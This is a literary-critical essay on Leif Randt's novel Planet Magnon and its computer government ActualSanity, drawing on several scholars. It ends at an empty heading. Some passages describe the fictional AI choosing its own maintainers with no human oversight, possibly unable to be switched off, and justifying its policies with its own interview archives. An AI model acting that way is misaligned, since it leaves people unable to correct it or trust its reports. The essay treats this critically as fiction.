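# Leif Randt's novel Planet Magnon and its computer government, ActualSanity

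## The author, the novel and its world

*Planet Magnon* is a science-fiction novel by the German writer Leif Randt. It takes place in a small invented solar system whose inhabitants no longer elect anyone. For 48 years, a computer system called ActualSanity has made the laws and distributed most of the money. Most people are content with this and put their energy into style instead, in voluntary communities called collectives, which compete for members and prestige. The plot gets going when a new collective of disappointed lovers, the Broken Hearts, begins releasing gas in public places.

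### Randt's third novel

Randt, born in Frankfurt in 1983, studied creative writing and cultural journalism in Gießen, London and Hildesheim, according to the International Literature Festival Berlin's page on him, *Leif Randt*. He names the early Peter Handke as his model but thinks films have influenced him more than books have. Catani and Kleinschmidt (2024), in *Popliteratur 3.0*, place *Planet Magnon* in a third phase of German pop literature, which has drawn on the media of its time since the 1960s.

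Randt's first novel, *Leuchtspielhaus* (2009), is set in London. His second, *Schimmernder Dunst über CobyCounty* (2011, "Shimmering Haze over CobyCounty"), is narrated by Wim, a young literary agent who lives in a prosperous seaside town where nothing goes badly wrong for long. When his girlfriend Carla leaves him by text message, he decides that this was probably sensible of her. A boy asks Wim why he is crying, and Wim answers that he wants to react appropriately. The town carries on as before even after voters throw out the mayor, a fire breaks out in the hills and a storm arrives.

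Christoph Kleinschmidt, in *Postromantische Liebe und Poetik der Vagheit* (2024), reads Randt's CobyCounty novel and *Planet Magnon* as moving in opposite directions. The people of CobyCounty are still moving from romantic love, with its total devotion to one person, to something cooler and more negotiable. In *Planet Magnon* the narrator's collective has completed that change, and romantic love returns from outside as a threat. Randt's fourth novel, *Allegro Pastell* (2020), is set in the Germany of the late 2010s instead of an invented place, and follows a long-distance couple trying to keep much the same balance.

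Kiepenheuer & Witsch, based in Cologne, published *Planet Magnon* in March 2015 at 304 pages, with a paperback in 2017. Its page on the novel lists one foreign rights sale, to an Indonesian publisher, and no English edition. The only English translation is a sample by Jen Calleja, which covers the prologue, the first six numbered sections and a long excerpt from the glossary. By contrast, Randt's *Allegro Pastell* became a bestseller, and the publisher's page on that novel records the sale of world English rights to Granta.

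Marten Eliot narrates the novel in the first person and the present tense, with flashbacks to his school years, and he explains little that he takes for granted. The book opens with a prologue, followed by the main story, which is told in episodes whose chapters are named after planets. The glossary at the back matters more than most because it gives the reader most of the facts about the solar system, in the flat tone of an encyclopedia. It is not quite a neutral source, even within the fiction, since several entries cite the archives of ActualSanity's own interview minutes.

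### Six planets, ten collectives

The solar system that Randt (2015), in *Planet Magnon*, lays out has six planets and two moons, and it is tiny. Going by the diameters in the glossary, only Blink, the largest planet, is bigger than Earth's Moon. In the German text, Randt (2017), in *Planet Magnon*, has Marten look out from a roof in Blossom City at four highways that fan out and join up again, 8,740 kilometres later, in the east of the city. Blossom's circumference works out at about 8,700 kilometres, so the roads must run right round the planet. (Calleja's English puts the junction 8,740 kilometres east of the city, which loses the effect.)

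Blossom is the metropolis. Snoop has mountains and thermal baths, Cromit has beaches and summer camps, and Blink is largely nature reserve. Sega is small, warm and mostly covered in shallow water, and became habitable only in the year 28. Toadstool, where people went for winter sports a century ago, now takes everybody's rubbish. People keep long-necked dinosaurs as pets and also eat them. The first version of ActualSanity floats on a shuttle beside a turquoise moon.

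Years count from the computer's introduction, so the story takes place in 48 a. AS, "after ActualSanity". Everything earlier goes by the name of the Old Times, when the planets held elections and the collectives were hostile to one another. Collectives are thus older than the computer, but they now do much of the work that a party, a church or a family might do elsewhere. About 31 per cent of the population belongs to none. Randt opens the book with a list of the ten most popular, sorted by two distinctions:

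| | Pragmatic (with figureheads) | Ideal (without figureheads) |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional** (from the Old Times) | Kelly, Westphal | Volta, Zelda |
| **Modern** (founded since the year 0) | Dolfin, Fuel, Purple, Shift | CX-2, Post-Volta |

A pragmatic collective picks High Fellows (*Spitzenfellows* in German), members who represent it in public and exemplify its style. It can also choose whom to admit. An ideal collective has no High Fellows and must admit anyone who signs up, so many of its members do nothing and many drop out. One glossary entry counts Westphal among the ideal collectives of the Old Times, so either Westphal has since become pragmatic or Randt made a mistake.

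The Dolfins, founded in the year 7, are modern, pragmatic and selective. They run an academy in Blossom City that takes children from the age of twelve, and they value good looks, good brands and reticence. They have never published a definition of themselves. The Shifts, founded in the same year, admit everyone. They wear precise haircuts and often glasses, run tidy bistros with seasonal menus, and have love affairs in groups of three or four. Marten likes the bistros but finds the love affairs a little showy.

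The Zeldas are traditional and ideal, with large families, formal manners and workshops for finding a mate. In the prologue the fifteen-year-old Marten and his friends see a red-haired girl on a poster for tobacco on Cromit and look her up on their phones. They find that she has links to the Zeldas, whom nobody associates with smoking. Weeks later the boys discover that the tobacco is not for sale anywhere. Marten had suspected a Zelda image campaign from the start, and whoever designed the poster had counted on the boys looking her up. Before the gas, collectives compete in roughly this way.

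The post-Voltas, modern and ideal, emerged after a predicted catastrophe did not happen. Some 170 years earlier, a boy physicist named Volta had calculated that Toadstool would leave its orbit in the year 31 and ram Blossom. His followers waited on the rooftops, but Toadstool stayed where it was. One faction of the Voltas blamed an error in the calculations, while another decided that the solar system had collapsed long ago and founded a new collective on that belief. Post-Voltas wear sack-like clothes and eat deep-fried fish in windowless halls, wiping the grease on themselves. Small groups of Dolfins sometimes join them for the fish and adopt a suitably post-Volta attitude. Marten is proud of this, as he thinks the Dolfins have a distinctive gift for finding what is beautiful in any movement and using it.

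Each glossary entry on a collective lists the usual criticisms of that collective. The Dolfins are criticized for elitism and hubris, the Shifts for superficiality, and the Zeldas for paranoia. Dishonesty is the last criticism listed for all seven collectives with an entry in the English excerpt.

### PostPragmaticJoy and magnon

The Dolfins teach PostPragmaticJoy at their academy, an idea Randt had put forward under his own name before he gave it to them. In a 2014 essay on it in the literary magazine *BELLA triste*, he called it a goal and a dim inkling behind his texts. Kleinschmidt quotes the essay's central passage, which amounts to a short set of instructions: grieve without crying, be open and friendly but strict, keep things in balance, don't fool yourself, and distil the best possible state from the given circumstances.

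In the novel, the idea has professors, a theory and an abbreviation, PPJ. The glossary entry covers all the techniques the Dolfins use to try to secure the highest possible quality of life for their members, from meditation and playful conversation to experiments with drugs. They aim for a suspended state in which certain opposites stop contradicting each other: intoxication and sobriety, watching oneself and watching others, doing one's duty and amusing oneself. This is a stranger aim than moderation, since an accomplished Dolfin would be drunk and clear-headed at the same time. In the post-pragmatic dance classes, pupils learn to dance both in complete alertness and in a meditative state, and ideally they switch between the two without planning to.

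The prologue introduces another technique. Marten's friend Duncan, a skinny and unhappy boy, finds that he can give himself goose bumps at will, without music or a cold wind, by looking out to sea for a moment. He thinks he could teach it, though it would need a better name. Thirteen years later he is probably the most influential teacher of PPJ theory in the collective, thanks to an article about the father he ran away from. Outsiders complain that the doctrine is vague, and it is hard to disagree. Kleinschmidt does find a consistent rule in it, though. Dolfins try to weaken extreme feelings and make some use of the bad ones, rather than become indifferent.

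Magnon, the drug of the title, is meant to produce the suspended state directly. The Dolfins make this copper-coloured liquid in their own laboratories, where they first used it in the year 41. Members at first received it as a reward for finishing their training at twenty-one. In 46 the collective lowered the age to nineteen and began to treat the experience as essential to being a Dolfin. Members give conflicting accounts of the effect: older ones write of a "spherical objectivity", younger ones of a "meta euphoria" that is unlike sport or alcohol but somehow compatible with both. Marten already found a "productive shelter" in drinking as a schoolboy, and he regards magnon as the real one. The Dolfins ration the drug by fixed rules and cycles, and they plan to supply it to everyone else eventually.

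### The roof, the smoke and the tour

Marten is 28 when the main story starts. He grew up on Snoop with a reclusive great-aunt and her dinosaur, Bruce, after his parents "left our solar system". Randt uses the same phrase for a teacher who seems to have been ill and for an engineer who had a shuttle accident, so the parents are quite possibly dead, though Marten does not discuss it. He joined the Dolfins at thirteen. On the flight home from the summer camp in the prologue, the same teacher, who may have been sleepwalking, leaned over and told him that he would be a great Dolfin and bring about a new beginning. The teacher also told him to watch the people closest to him, and Marten believed all of it.

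In the first chapter, Marten is on the roof of his apartment building on a clear autumn morning with his arm around Kristen, who manages an orphanage and belongs to no collective. Until they are old, Dolfins put a time limit on every love affair, on the theory that people who support each other without getting lost in each other will stay interested for longer. Marten has decided that today is a good day to end this one. "We will enjoy looking back on our time together," he reflects, with Kristen still in his arms. He expects to be sad for a while and to draw energy from the sadness. He thinks Kristen will manage this too, if less easily.

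Kleinschmidt reads the scene as Dolfin doctrine working as intended and calls the break-up consensual. That seems generous, because neither Marten nor Kristen has mentioned it aloud. Marten believes it doesn't need saying, and when Kristen kisses him he supposes she senses it might be the last time, but the reader has only his account. The parting is certainly planned and friendly, but Marten may have done all the planning.

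A neighbour, a post-Volta in a wheelchair who has come up to smoke, interrupts them. He is the first to see mint-coloured smoke rising between the buildings to the west, thin and then in thick clouds. Sirens start below, and the neighbour murmurs that it was only a matter of time. Marten puts this down to post-Volta pessimism. He feels his messenger vibrate, gives Kristen a last hug and leaves.

The smoke comes from a market square, and Professor Gromwell, a senior Dolfin, tells Marten that somebody released it on purpose. It is Ketasol, a colourless drug that is easy to colour with food dye. A small dose makes people indecisive and nostalgic, a larger one causes panic and paralysis, and a very large one can do permanent harm. A similar incident has taken place at a thermal bath on Snoop, but nobody has been hurt in either place. Gromwell suspects a new collective of people with broken hearts,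 known privately as the Hanks, a name he puts in italics with a hand gesture as he says it. Their targets so far, the Shifts at the market and the Purples at the bath, are young collectives with new ideas about love, so the Dolfins could be next. Gromwell speaks of "actual violence", though Marten notes that the professor has never lived through a violent period.

Marten and a colleague, Emma Glendale, are the new High Fellows of the Dolfins, the youngest in the collective's history. Applications to the academy have been falling, so the pair will go on tour to reverse the trend, starting on Sega, where the Dolfins have never recruited. Marten hands his courses over to Gordon, an old schoolfriend. Gordon is worried about Lando, who shared their room at the summer camp and was once a contender for High Fellow. Lando has left the Dolfins and is growing ganja on a plantation on Cromit. In his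 seminar voice, Marten tells Gordon that it is wrong to fear new collectives, since the Dolfins will soak up their impulses like a sponge.

Marten and Emma set out to recruit, but in Kleinschmidt's account they soon have to win back Dolfins who have left and then follow the trail of the Broken Hearts. The two tasks turn out to be connected. One of the Dolfins who left is Gordon, who withdrew to a farm on Cromit after learning that Preston, a man he used to love, is now with a Shift. Gordon calls his condition a relapse. Marten also lapses when he drinks spiked punch at a Dolfin party and goes back to Kristen. The punch may contain magnon or something added by the Broken Hearts. Afterwards he regrets having lost all "productive distance".

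## How ActualSanity governs, and why most people accept it

Marten describes the government in a single paragraph, which makes up the whole second chapter. He begins by reporting that people say ActualSanity has greatly sped up the history of the solar system, and admits that he knows little about this. The system seems to him to be a few steps ahead of its time in areas he rarely or never follows, and he doesn't notice that these are the areas he is least able to judge. Readers have to turn to the glossary to learn how the government works.

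### How the legislators lost their jobs

Randt's entry on the Old Times describes their last decades as a dark period when nobody could pass new laws and people and institutions fought more and more over property. Marten also mentions long arguments over reforms that never came. The Alliance of Technologists, a group of scientists from five collectives, worked for over eight years on a replacement. The mix of collectives counts in the project's favour, since scientists from only one might have built a machine that served their own side. Three of the five collectives had died out by the year 23, despite having helped to found the new order.

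ActualSanity took power on the first day of the year 0. All professional legislators lost their posts, but ActualSanity took over paying them. Collectives that had mostly drafted policy needed a new purpose. The Zeldas, who had supplied some of the scientists who made that work redundant, found one. Cosmo, McPride and Jefferson did not, and the last of them was gone by the year 11. The entry mentions no bloodshed or vote, and it leaves open who dismissed the legislators.

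### Fears, sales figures and 79 per cent of the money

ActualSanity uses physical data, including sales figures and cases of illness, and psychological data, which covers fears, desires and levels of satisfaction. It turns the psychological data into numbers by methods that it constantly updates itself. It then fits its laws to the statistics, and Marten thinks the fit gets closer over the years. The entry gives no formula for weighing fears against illnesses.

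Kleinschmidt sees the novel's central conflict as one between statistical, algorithmic reason and an emotional movement against it. He notes that people in the novel blame the Old Times for "emotional" wrong decisions, which the computer's calculations have replaced. But ActualSanity also counts feelings among its inputs, which complicates this contrast. A widespread fear can presumably change a law even if it is unfounded.

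The system also holds 79 per cent of the available funds in the solar system. It distributes them to urban planning, transport and health, and to collectives and non-profit organisations, under a "bill of fairness" whose terms the entry does not give. Kristen's orphanage probably depends on this money. The other 21 per cent circulates in what the inhabitants call the Bonus Economy, which consists mainly of small businesses such as boutiques, specialist food and drug shops, taxi firms, hair salons and restaurants. People can still get ahead by selling things to each other, but a government that controls this much of the money rarely needs to forbid an activity, because it can stop funding it.

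A bridge connects the original system's shuttle to the turquoise moon. Back-ups run on Blossom, Snoop and Cromit, and two more are under way for Blink and Sega. The moon is regularly visible from all six planets, and there were sightseeing tours of it until the year 24, when people lost interest.

The last of the original engineers, Josefin Hazelwood, died in a shuttle accident two years before the story begins, at the age of 97. She had been working on new units for the system until that day. The entry doesn't hint at foul play. None of ActualSanity's designers is left to explain it, and the system chooses the rotating teams that maintain it. Rotation might be a sensible precaution, since a permanent crew would have a great deal of power. But the only people with direct access to the government are those it has chosen, and the entry mentions no human body that oversees them. It also doesn't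 state whether anyone could still switch the system off.

### Four decisions

ActualSanity's boldest decision on record was to switch off the internet in the year 38. The network, also known as the Pla-Net, had linked Blossom, Cromit and Snoop since 28 and reached Blink and Sega in 35. About 20 per cent of people used it at the start, and 91 per cent did by 38. The glossary entry gives no reason for the shutdown. Regional networks followed, with ActualSanity's support. They mainly carry information within a single collective, which has reminded at least one scholar of filter bubbles. People consider them better configured and easier to use than the old internet.

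This is hard to defend on any ordinary idea of consent, since nine in ten people had chosen what the government took away. A defender could answer that people may keep using a network that makes them miserable because everybody else is on it, and that a system that measures misery directly could detect this when sales or votes would not reveal it. This is a serious argument that many phone users will find appealing, but it depends entirely on the measurements being right.

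A small episode in the prologue anticipates the shutdown. The driver taking the boys to summer camp shields the bus from the network for the whole journey, and they believe that the highways of Cromit have no internet. Marten finds out at some point and isn't angry. He remembers the man as the ideal chauffeur, "never imposing, always in control", who also knew how to steer the boys' taste in music. Randt doesn't draw the comparison, but the description also fits the government Marten believes he lives under.

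The system is at its fairest and its most coercive on Toadstool, the waste planet since the year 2. Machines do 94 per cent of the work of destroying and compacting the rubbish, but they need human operators. ActualSanity picks these by lottery from the whole population, trains them quickly and sends them there for a few weeks at a time. The average temperature is around freezing, and nobody can go outside without protective clothing. Elected governments have usually left such work to people poor enough to take it, but under ActualSanity a professor is as likely to go as a waiter, at least if the lottery is honest. The entry doesn't mention a right to refuse. In the year 31, when the Voltas expected Toadstool to ram Blossom, workers chosen by lottery were on the planet sorting waste, so ActualSanity had apparently kept the lottery going despite the prophecy.

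The coach shuttle was an electric bus that could fly short distances. Holidaymakers used it from the year 24, and the boys in the prologue are travelling in one. Flying took so much energy that it was hardly practical, and ActualSanity stopped production in 39. Five years later, the Fuel collective on Blink had the largest community of coach shuttle enthusiasts. People on every planet now speculate as a hobby about whether production might resume. Under the old system they might have campaigned for it, but now they guess at the government's next move much as they might guess at the weather.

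ActualSanity has kept the Dolfins' funding the same even though the collective is shrinking, because fewer people apply and its committees won't lower the standard. ActualSanity still rates the "aesthetic and communicative importance" of the Dolfins very highly. Its continued support as the public drifts away counts against the idea that it merely adds up what is popular. Marten takes the funding as evidence that the committees are right, and he has every reason to trust a system whose decisions keep favoring his side.

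### The screens over Blossom

The conversation on the roof, just before the smoke, best shows the system's reasoning. The post-Volta neighbour asks Marten and Kristen whether they are enjoying the beautiful light of the epiphildria. When Kristen asks what that is, he explains that it is months-old pollutants, which drift over from Toadstool and poison the lungs and the skin. The glossary defines epiphildria as optical illusions, from acrid pink to warm orange, that foreign matter causes in a planet's atmosphere. Post-Volta theorists hold that this matter is dangerous and that epiphildria have become much more frequent on Blossom, Snoop and Blink since Toadstool began taking waste.

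Marten doesn't believe it. He knows of hundred-year-old photographs that show a similar light, from long before Toadstool took any waste. His objection is weaker than he thinks, because the photographs show only that such light can occur without the waste, while the theorists claim that there is more of it now. The neighbour replies that the link was proved long ago, and asks why else there would be protective screens over Blossom. Marten answers that the screens are there because they reassure most people.

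In Calleja's English translation, the neighbour responds with "Now please", which sounds exasperated. In Randt's German, he breathes "Na bitte", roughly "there you are", as if Marten had just conceded the point. Marten concludes that the man has no idea how ActualSanity makes decisions, and each of them thinks the same sentence has proved him right.

If the neighbour is correct, ActualSanity has found a physical danger and acted on it, as a system that counts cases of illness should. But the waste went to Toadstool under ActualSanity's rule, presumably by its decision, so the screens would be protecting Blossom from one of the government's own policies. They would also be protecting people who don't know about the danger, including a man who teaches at an academy.

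Marten defends the screens with a stranger explanation. He says they have no physical function and work only by being seen. In his account, a majority ("Mehrheit" in the German) were afraid, ActualSanity registered the fear, and the screens reduced it. Majorities therefore still matter in this solar system, as a statistic about public fear. By the system's own measure, the project would be a success even if the danger had never existed.

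The screens calm the majority, but they have also confirmed the minority in its fear. The neighbour cites them as evidence of the poison, and anyone who sides with him will want the screens to stay. Publishing measurements of the air might have done more good, though Marten doesn't mention any, and neither does the neighbour when he insists that the link is proved.

A ruler that tries to lower fear can do so by removing a hazard, hiding it, or putting something comforting in the sky, and fear statistics can't show which it did. A defender of ActualSanity can reasonably reply that the system also counts illness, so if the light were poisoning people, hospital figures would show it and the system would have to respond. This is a good safeguard if illness carries enough weight in the calculation, but nobody on the roof can check, because the same system holds both the fear and illness figures.

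This doesn't trouble Marten. His collective trains its members to manage their feelings, so a government that manages the feelings of a planet must look to him like good practice on a larger scale. A moment later, the mint-coloured smoke rises from the market, and the screens don't help because the smoke comes from below.

### "For most of us"

Aunt Sam's defence of ActualSanity is the most credible, because she remembers life before it and has no great love for the present. When Marten is thirteen and about to leave for the academy, he asks her about "the best of all possible worlds", a phrase from the philosopher Leibniz that Voltaire mocked in *Candide*. The writers of the magazine *Scala* keep implying that things have never been better, and Marten wants to know whether they are right. She soon answers: "Now is probably the best time. For most of us." Marten understands that she isn't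 counting herself. Her great regret, which a government could do little about, is that she left a woman named Kate for a man named Keanu in the Old Times.

Her verdict is modest and hard to dismiss. Gromwell, a senior professor, can apparently remember no violence in 48 years. People now quarrel over haircuts and love affairs instead of laws and property. The state pays for health and transport, nobody has to spend a lifetime on reforms that fail, and everyone shares the unpleasant work on Toadstool equally. Kleinschmidt quotes the novel's back cover, which advertises a "wise" computer reason and an era of peace and self-control, though it is unclear how seriously the publisher meant this.

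Marten's own case rests on two further points. The first is that ActualSanity corrects itself. As a child he learned to believe that it sees everything and does everything right, but as an adult he knows that some of its analyses fail and that it fixes its mistakes quickly. This would be an advantage over parliaments that argued for years and then did nothing. But he gives no example, and the two bans in the glossary, on the internet and on coach shuttles, are still in force after nine or ten years. The bans may not have been mistakes, but ActualSanity decides what counts as a mistake, using figures it produces by its own methods. Marten's adult faith is also harder to shake than his childhood one, because he now takes an error he hears about as a sign that the system is about to improve, rather than as evidence against it.

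ActualSanity also "includes everyone". Elections and lobbying favour people who organise, and almost a third of the population belongs to no collective. Marten says that the system observes these people as closely as it observes the public actions of large groups, so nobody needs to be loud to get attention. For someone like Kristen, who works overtime and has no High Fellow to speak for her, this may be better representation than a vote. It is also surveillance. Marten himself uses the word "observed", but he treats this as inclusion and doesn't seem to notice that anyone might see a difference.

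These arguments explain much of the acceptance, but habit and money must explain some of it too. If the old voting age was similar to ours, nobody under about sixty-five can have voted. Most collectives that might object take ActualSanity's money. The traditional ones still debate its latest decisions, and nothing suggests that they get into trouble for it, but their debates have no political effect because there is no office to win. Marten, a Dolfin, reports that his collective and most others regard ActualSanity as the most magical achievement of their civilisation, perhaps closely followed by the drug magnon. The praise is probably sincere, given how highly Dolfins value magnon.

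### The interview minutes

Much of the irony is in the glossary, where the serious tone makes it easy to miss. The claim that people came to feel liberated after the internet shutdown is followed by a source in brackets, the archives of the AS interview minutes. The government cut off a network that 91 per cent of people used, and the evidence that they were glad comes from its own files. The claim might still be true, but the shutdown also removed the main place where people on different planets could have compared their reactions and found that they weren't glad. The German wording, which Marvin Baudisch quotes in his chapter of the volume by Catani and Kleinschmidt, is a little more cautious than the English translation. In the German, a feeling of liberation won out "in the course of time", while in the English a "strong sense of liberation" simply set in.

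The same archive is also cited on less important subjects, such as the opinion of leading stylists that glyceren, a hard-wearing cloth once popular in Blossom City, is unlikely to come back into fashion. It is also the source for a criticism of Snoop, the planet with the most people outside any collective, where "critical observers" see a mistaken cult of separation. The archive thus covers constitutional matters and clothing in the same tone, and it presents people outside the collectives as a problem, even though ActualSanity supposedly includes them.

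The magazine *Scala*, which the Kelly collective published from 25 to 40, is another case. For years people blamed its end on falling support from ActualSanity, but the glossary attributes it to a conflict of interest among the editors. This correction clears the government of blame. It also confirms that ActualSanity had funded a magazine whose writers kept hinting that life had never been better.

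The glossary repeatedly mentions accusations of dishonesty against the collectives, but it explains them for only one type. Groups that control their membership call open groups dishonest because so many of the open groups' registered members are inactive. Elsewhere the word appears seven times without explanation, so it no longer distinguishes one group from another. The entry on ActualSanity has no line for criticism. It mentions occasional discussion and concludes that confidence in the system "can be described as steadily growing", but gives no figure, although the glossary has percentages for nearly everything else.

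ActualSanity governs by what people fear, want and feel satisfied with, and it evidently learns some of this by interviewing them. These entries raise a problem that Randt never spells out, which is that the interviews are full of lies if the inhabitants are right about one another. The glossary may also be an official publication, since it has no named author and draws on official files. This is a guess, but it would explain why only the government escapes criticism.

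ActualSanity doesn't speak in the opening chapters, where people know it by its laws, its budget and its light in the sky. It never narrates either. Baudisch points out that Marten tells the entire story apart from some letters and an interview by the Broken Hearts. ActualSanity comes closest to speaking in a later scene that Baudisch quotes. Marten, in poor emotional shape, is in a taxi and plans to humiliate the driver, who irritates him, with a large tip. When he asks what he owes, the driver tells him that owing is over. The fare display shows only the word ENJOY in friendly, glowing letters, which the driver explains is an "Instruction of the AS".

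He may mean only that the ride is free, in which case somebody else could have chosen the word. Taxi firms belong to the Bonus Economy, the 21 per cent that ActualSanity is supposed to leave alone, so the instruction reaches further than the glossary's division of the money suggests. Marten gets a free ride but loses the chance to be unpleasant about it, so the word is both a gift and an order if it does come from ActualSanity.

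## The Broken Hearts' case against the system, and how the revolt ends

The Broken Hearts make their case in an interview and in love letters that they circulate publicly across the planets. Kleinschmidt quotes one letter in which someone who signs as D. writes to A. after a long silence. D. had thought it better for A. to disappear and did not want to know where A. lived. But D. has never loved anyone more, and was really happy only that one time. "These feelings are part of me," D. writes, adding that they are beyond control and that D. no longer wants to control them.

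Most readers would find this confession ordinary, but it is a provocation in Marten's world because the Dolfins train their pupils to do what D. refuses to do. Kleinschmidt calls the Broken Hearts neo-romantics and names the letters and the gas attacks as their main sources of influence. The collective distributes the letters digitally, but the word "letter" still suggests an older, more intimate way of writing to one person.

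### Half happiness

The interview contains the Broken Hearts' political programme. According to Baudisch's summary in the volume by Catani and Kleinschmidt, they accuse the Dolfins of hollowing out people's emotional lives with the false promise that they can shut themselves off from pain. The Broken Hearts want others to acknowledge their pain and the public to learn about "institutional injustice in the spheres of emotion". They contrast the Dolfins' muted calm with what they call "half happiness". They also want to abolish ActualSanity because nobody can see how it works.

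D.'s letter suggests what "half happiness" might mean. D. had one real happiness, which is over, and would rather keep the memory along with the pain than have neither. The Dolfins also allow sadness, but they expect it to be useful. Before his grief has started, Marten plans to draw energy from the end of his affair with Kristen.

The charge of institutional injustice makes some sense because ActualSanity funds a collective that puts time limits on love and treats lasting attachment to one person as something to outgrow, though no institution made A. leave. The Zeldas weaken this complaint, because they offer large families and help with finding a mate to anyone who signs up. People who want lasting love can still look for it, though it is less fashionable.

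The Broken Hearts are less convincing about the government than about pain. They could argue that ActualSanity registers D.'s grief only as a low satisfaction figure to be raised, and that it treated a fear in much the same way when, according to Marten, it responded with the protective screens over Blossom. But this is a reason to open up the system's methods, and the Broken Hearts want to abolish the system. None of the demands that Kleinschmidt and Baudisch report includes a replacement. Kleinschmidt describes the promise as a return to individual self-determination, which could mean elections or being left alone.

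Their methods weaken their case further. Ketasol, the drug in the mint-coloured smoke, makes people indecisive and nostalgic, so the Broken Hearts make strangers feel something like a person who can't get over an old love. D. insists on feelings that belong to the self, but the shoppers' feelings at the market came from a drug they inhaled. The Dolfins also use a drug, magnon, to alter feelings, but they give it to members who have trained for it. According to the publisher's blurb, as reproduced by Schweitzer Online, the clouds also rise at summer camps, where collectives send their teenagers.

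### Gromwell's diagnosis

Professor Gromwell gives the Dolfins' reply on the day of the market attack. He says the attackers are deeply disappointed people who believed they would one day meet a single person who would change everything for good. That hope was bound to fail, he says, and now they want revenge. When Marten asks whether they want it on the partners who rejected them, Gromwell replies that he thinks the truth is more grotesque, because they blame "the conditions in which they were rejected" rather than any individual.

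The story of Marten's great-aunt Sam is good evidence for Gromwell. Her great regret, leaving Kate for Keanu, dates from the Old Times, before the Dolfins existed. Abolishing ActualSanity would restore the form of government under which she made that mistake. It also would not bring A. back to D., because that depends on A.

But Gromwell explains only why the Broken Hearts might hold their view, which does not show that the view is false. People often notice an unfair arrangement only once it has hurt them. He also speaks of the pain that they "believe they carry within them", as if he doubted that they were in pain at all, and this is just the attitude they complain about. (In Calleja's translation he calls them a "pathetic" collective, which is harsher than the original. The German word, *pathetisch*, means full of grand emotion.)

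Gromwell admits that the Dolfins have only vague information. He assumes that the Broken Hearts have no figureheads, though they turn out to have a leader, and Marten suspects that the professor does not fully understand his own explanation. Gromwell then declares that the Dolfins have always been strict but never cold. If people resent them for not returning their love, they will calmly look the other way, but if somebody tries to hurt them, they "cannot stand for it". Gromwell is a senior figure in a collective that teaches composure, but he struggles to stay composed as he says this. He avoids Marten's eyes, lifts his cup with both hands and apologises for a difficult day.

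Gordon's case is the most awkward for the Dolfins. Gromwell tells Marten that he was lucky to join so early, and that the people who released the gas were far less lucky. Gordon also joined early and later taught at the academy, yet he lost his composure at the news about Preston, without being gassed. Kleinschmidt notes that Gordon's jealousy and vulnerability are the feelings that the Broken Hearts spread through their letters. Gordon calls his state a relapse, a word used for illness or addiction. The Dolfins could reply that he had not practised enough, but they could say this about anyone who suffered, so no case would ever count against their method.

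### Two cans of magnon

Marten is the other Dolfin whose training fails. The spiked punch sends him back to Kristen, so he can at least blame the drink. Baudisch thinks it probably contained Ketasolfin, which has the opposite effect to magnon and leaves people torn and nostalgic.

Marten has no such excuse when he goes back to her again. Kristen challenges him about his behaviour as a High Fellow, and he considers several possible reactions. One is to reveal his sentimentality and admit that part of him is still interested in her. He is losing control in a very Dolfin way, because he weighs even this confession as one option among others. Kleinschmidt has the impression that Marten is acting from conviction this time, and takes the scene as a sign that the Broken Hearts strongly attract him too.

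The trail ends on Toadstool, the waste planet, where the Broken Hearts have their headquarters. Before the journey Marten has all drugs flushed from his body, but he packs two cans of magnon. On Toadstool he goes through an admission ritual, which brings him to the leader, known as the girl with the tiger mask. In a 2018 study of the posthuman in recent German literature, quoted by Kleinschmidt, Hanna Schumacher calls the bond between Marten and the leader "romantic-emotional". Marten seems about to change sides.

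The girl who leads the Broken Hearts already has a plan for Marten. The movement could adopt the Dolfins' system of High Fellows, and the story would be that he had broken her heart. Although her movement demands respect for real pain, she is ready to invent a heartbreak for publicity, much as somebody in the prologue advertised a tobacco that nobody could buy.

Marten then asks for one last ritual as a farewell to his old collective, and they drink the magnon together. Under its influence, it seems that nothing and nobody could break their hearts. The girl begins to dream of a "planet Magnon", a shelter where all the collectives would live by the principles of PostPragmaticJoy. The attraction between the two is "no longer interesting". Marten now commands the Broken Hearts with her as an equal, and she agrees to support the Dolfins' aims. An alliance replaces the coup, though they put it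 off to the "near future".

Marten predicted that the Dolfins would soak up new collectives like a sponge, and this now appears to be happening. It is less clear whether he meant to bring it about. He cleans every drug out of his body and then takes magnon to the enemy's headquarters. He may want a proper farewell, or he may have a plan. On the flight home from camp, Professor Mariano had advised him to "always play your own game".

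### Who absorbs whom

Scholars disagree about what the alliance amounts to, but in all their accounts ActualSanity stays in power. Immanuel Nover's article *Postpolitische Stagnation* (2016) is about this continuity. Its title refers to a society in which administration has replaced open conflict over how to live together. The article, as quoted by Baudisch, calls the Broken Hearts only "an apparent 'outside'". Many dystopian novels have a place from which people can resist the system. According to Kleinschmidt, both Nover and Schumacher find that Randt's rebels can hardly criticize ActualSanity from beyond its reach, although the novel seems to provide such a place. The system can absorb any criticism from within, so the revolt changes nothing.

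Much in the plot supports this argument. The rebels' refuge is the government's own rubbish dump. They organise themselves as a collective, like nearly everyone else with an idea about how to live, and their leader wants to copy the Dolfins' method of representation. In *Gute Zukünfte, schlechte Zukünfte* (2016), an essay in the Luxembourg magazine *forum*, Samuel Hamen finds a similar immobility in the culture around the novel. Hamen thinks people have given up hoping for a better future and now merely manage the risks of the present. Randt's characters are sated and even-tempered, and mostly look after their own mental wellbeing, so they have little reason to want a different society.

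A system with nothing outside it stagnates only if it can absorb every challenge. Reformers and revolutionaries have usually grown up inside the system they opposed, and some of them have changed it. The novel shows the system absorbing one challenge, and that required a shared drink of magnon. Without it, the Broken Hearts would still have had a leader who wanted to take over the Dolfins and at least one High Fellow willing to help her.

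Baudisch reads the ending more specifically, as a victory for the Dolfins. In this reading, the two collectives appear to join forces, but the Dolfins co-opt the Broken Hearts and restore PostPragmaticJoy in an improved form. The girl's dream supports this, because she now wants a whole planet run on Dolfin principles and named after a Dolfin drug. She has also found a state in which hearts don't break, and if her brokenhearted followers join her in it, they will have nothing left to fight for.

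Kleinschmidt considers this outcome plausible but not certain. The girl's original plan was to absorb the Dolfins, and Marten's new position could still serve it. A real synthesis is also possible. Marten and the girl look like a classic romantic couple, two chosen people whom it is hard to imagine with anyone else, but the magnon makes their attraction seem unimportant, in keeping with Dolfin doctrine. Kleinschmidt's best point is that the drug wears off, so after Marten leaves Toadstool, the girl may sober up and remember that she was planning a revolution.

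Baudisch seems right about the scene, in which the girl makes nearly every concession. Kleinschmidt is more careful about what follows, but his point about the drug could also help the Dolfins. If the alliance lasts only as long as the magnon does, the girl will need more of it, and the Dolfins make it in their own laboratories and intend to supply everyone eventually. A collective that wanted to take over the Dolfins would first have to find another source.

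### Did ActualSanity stage the revolt?

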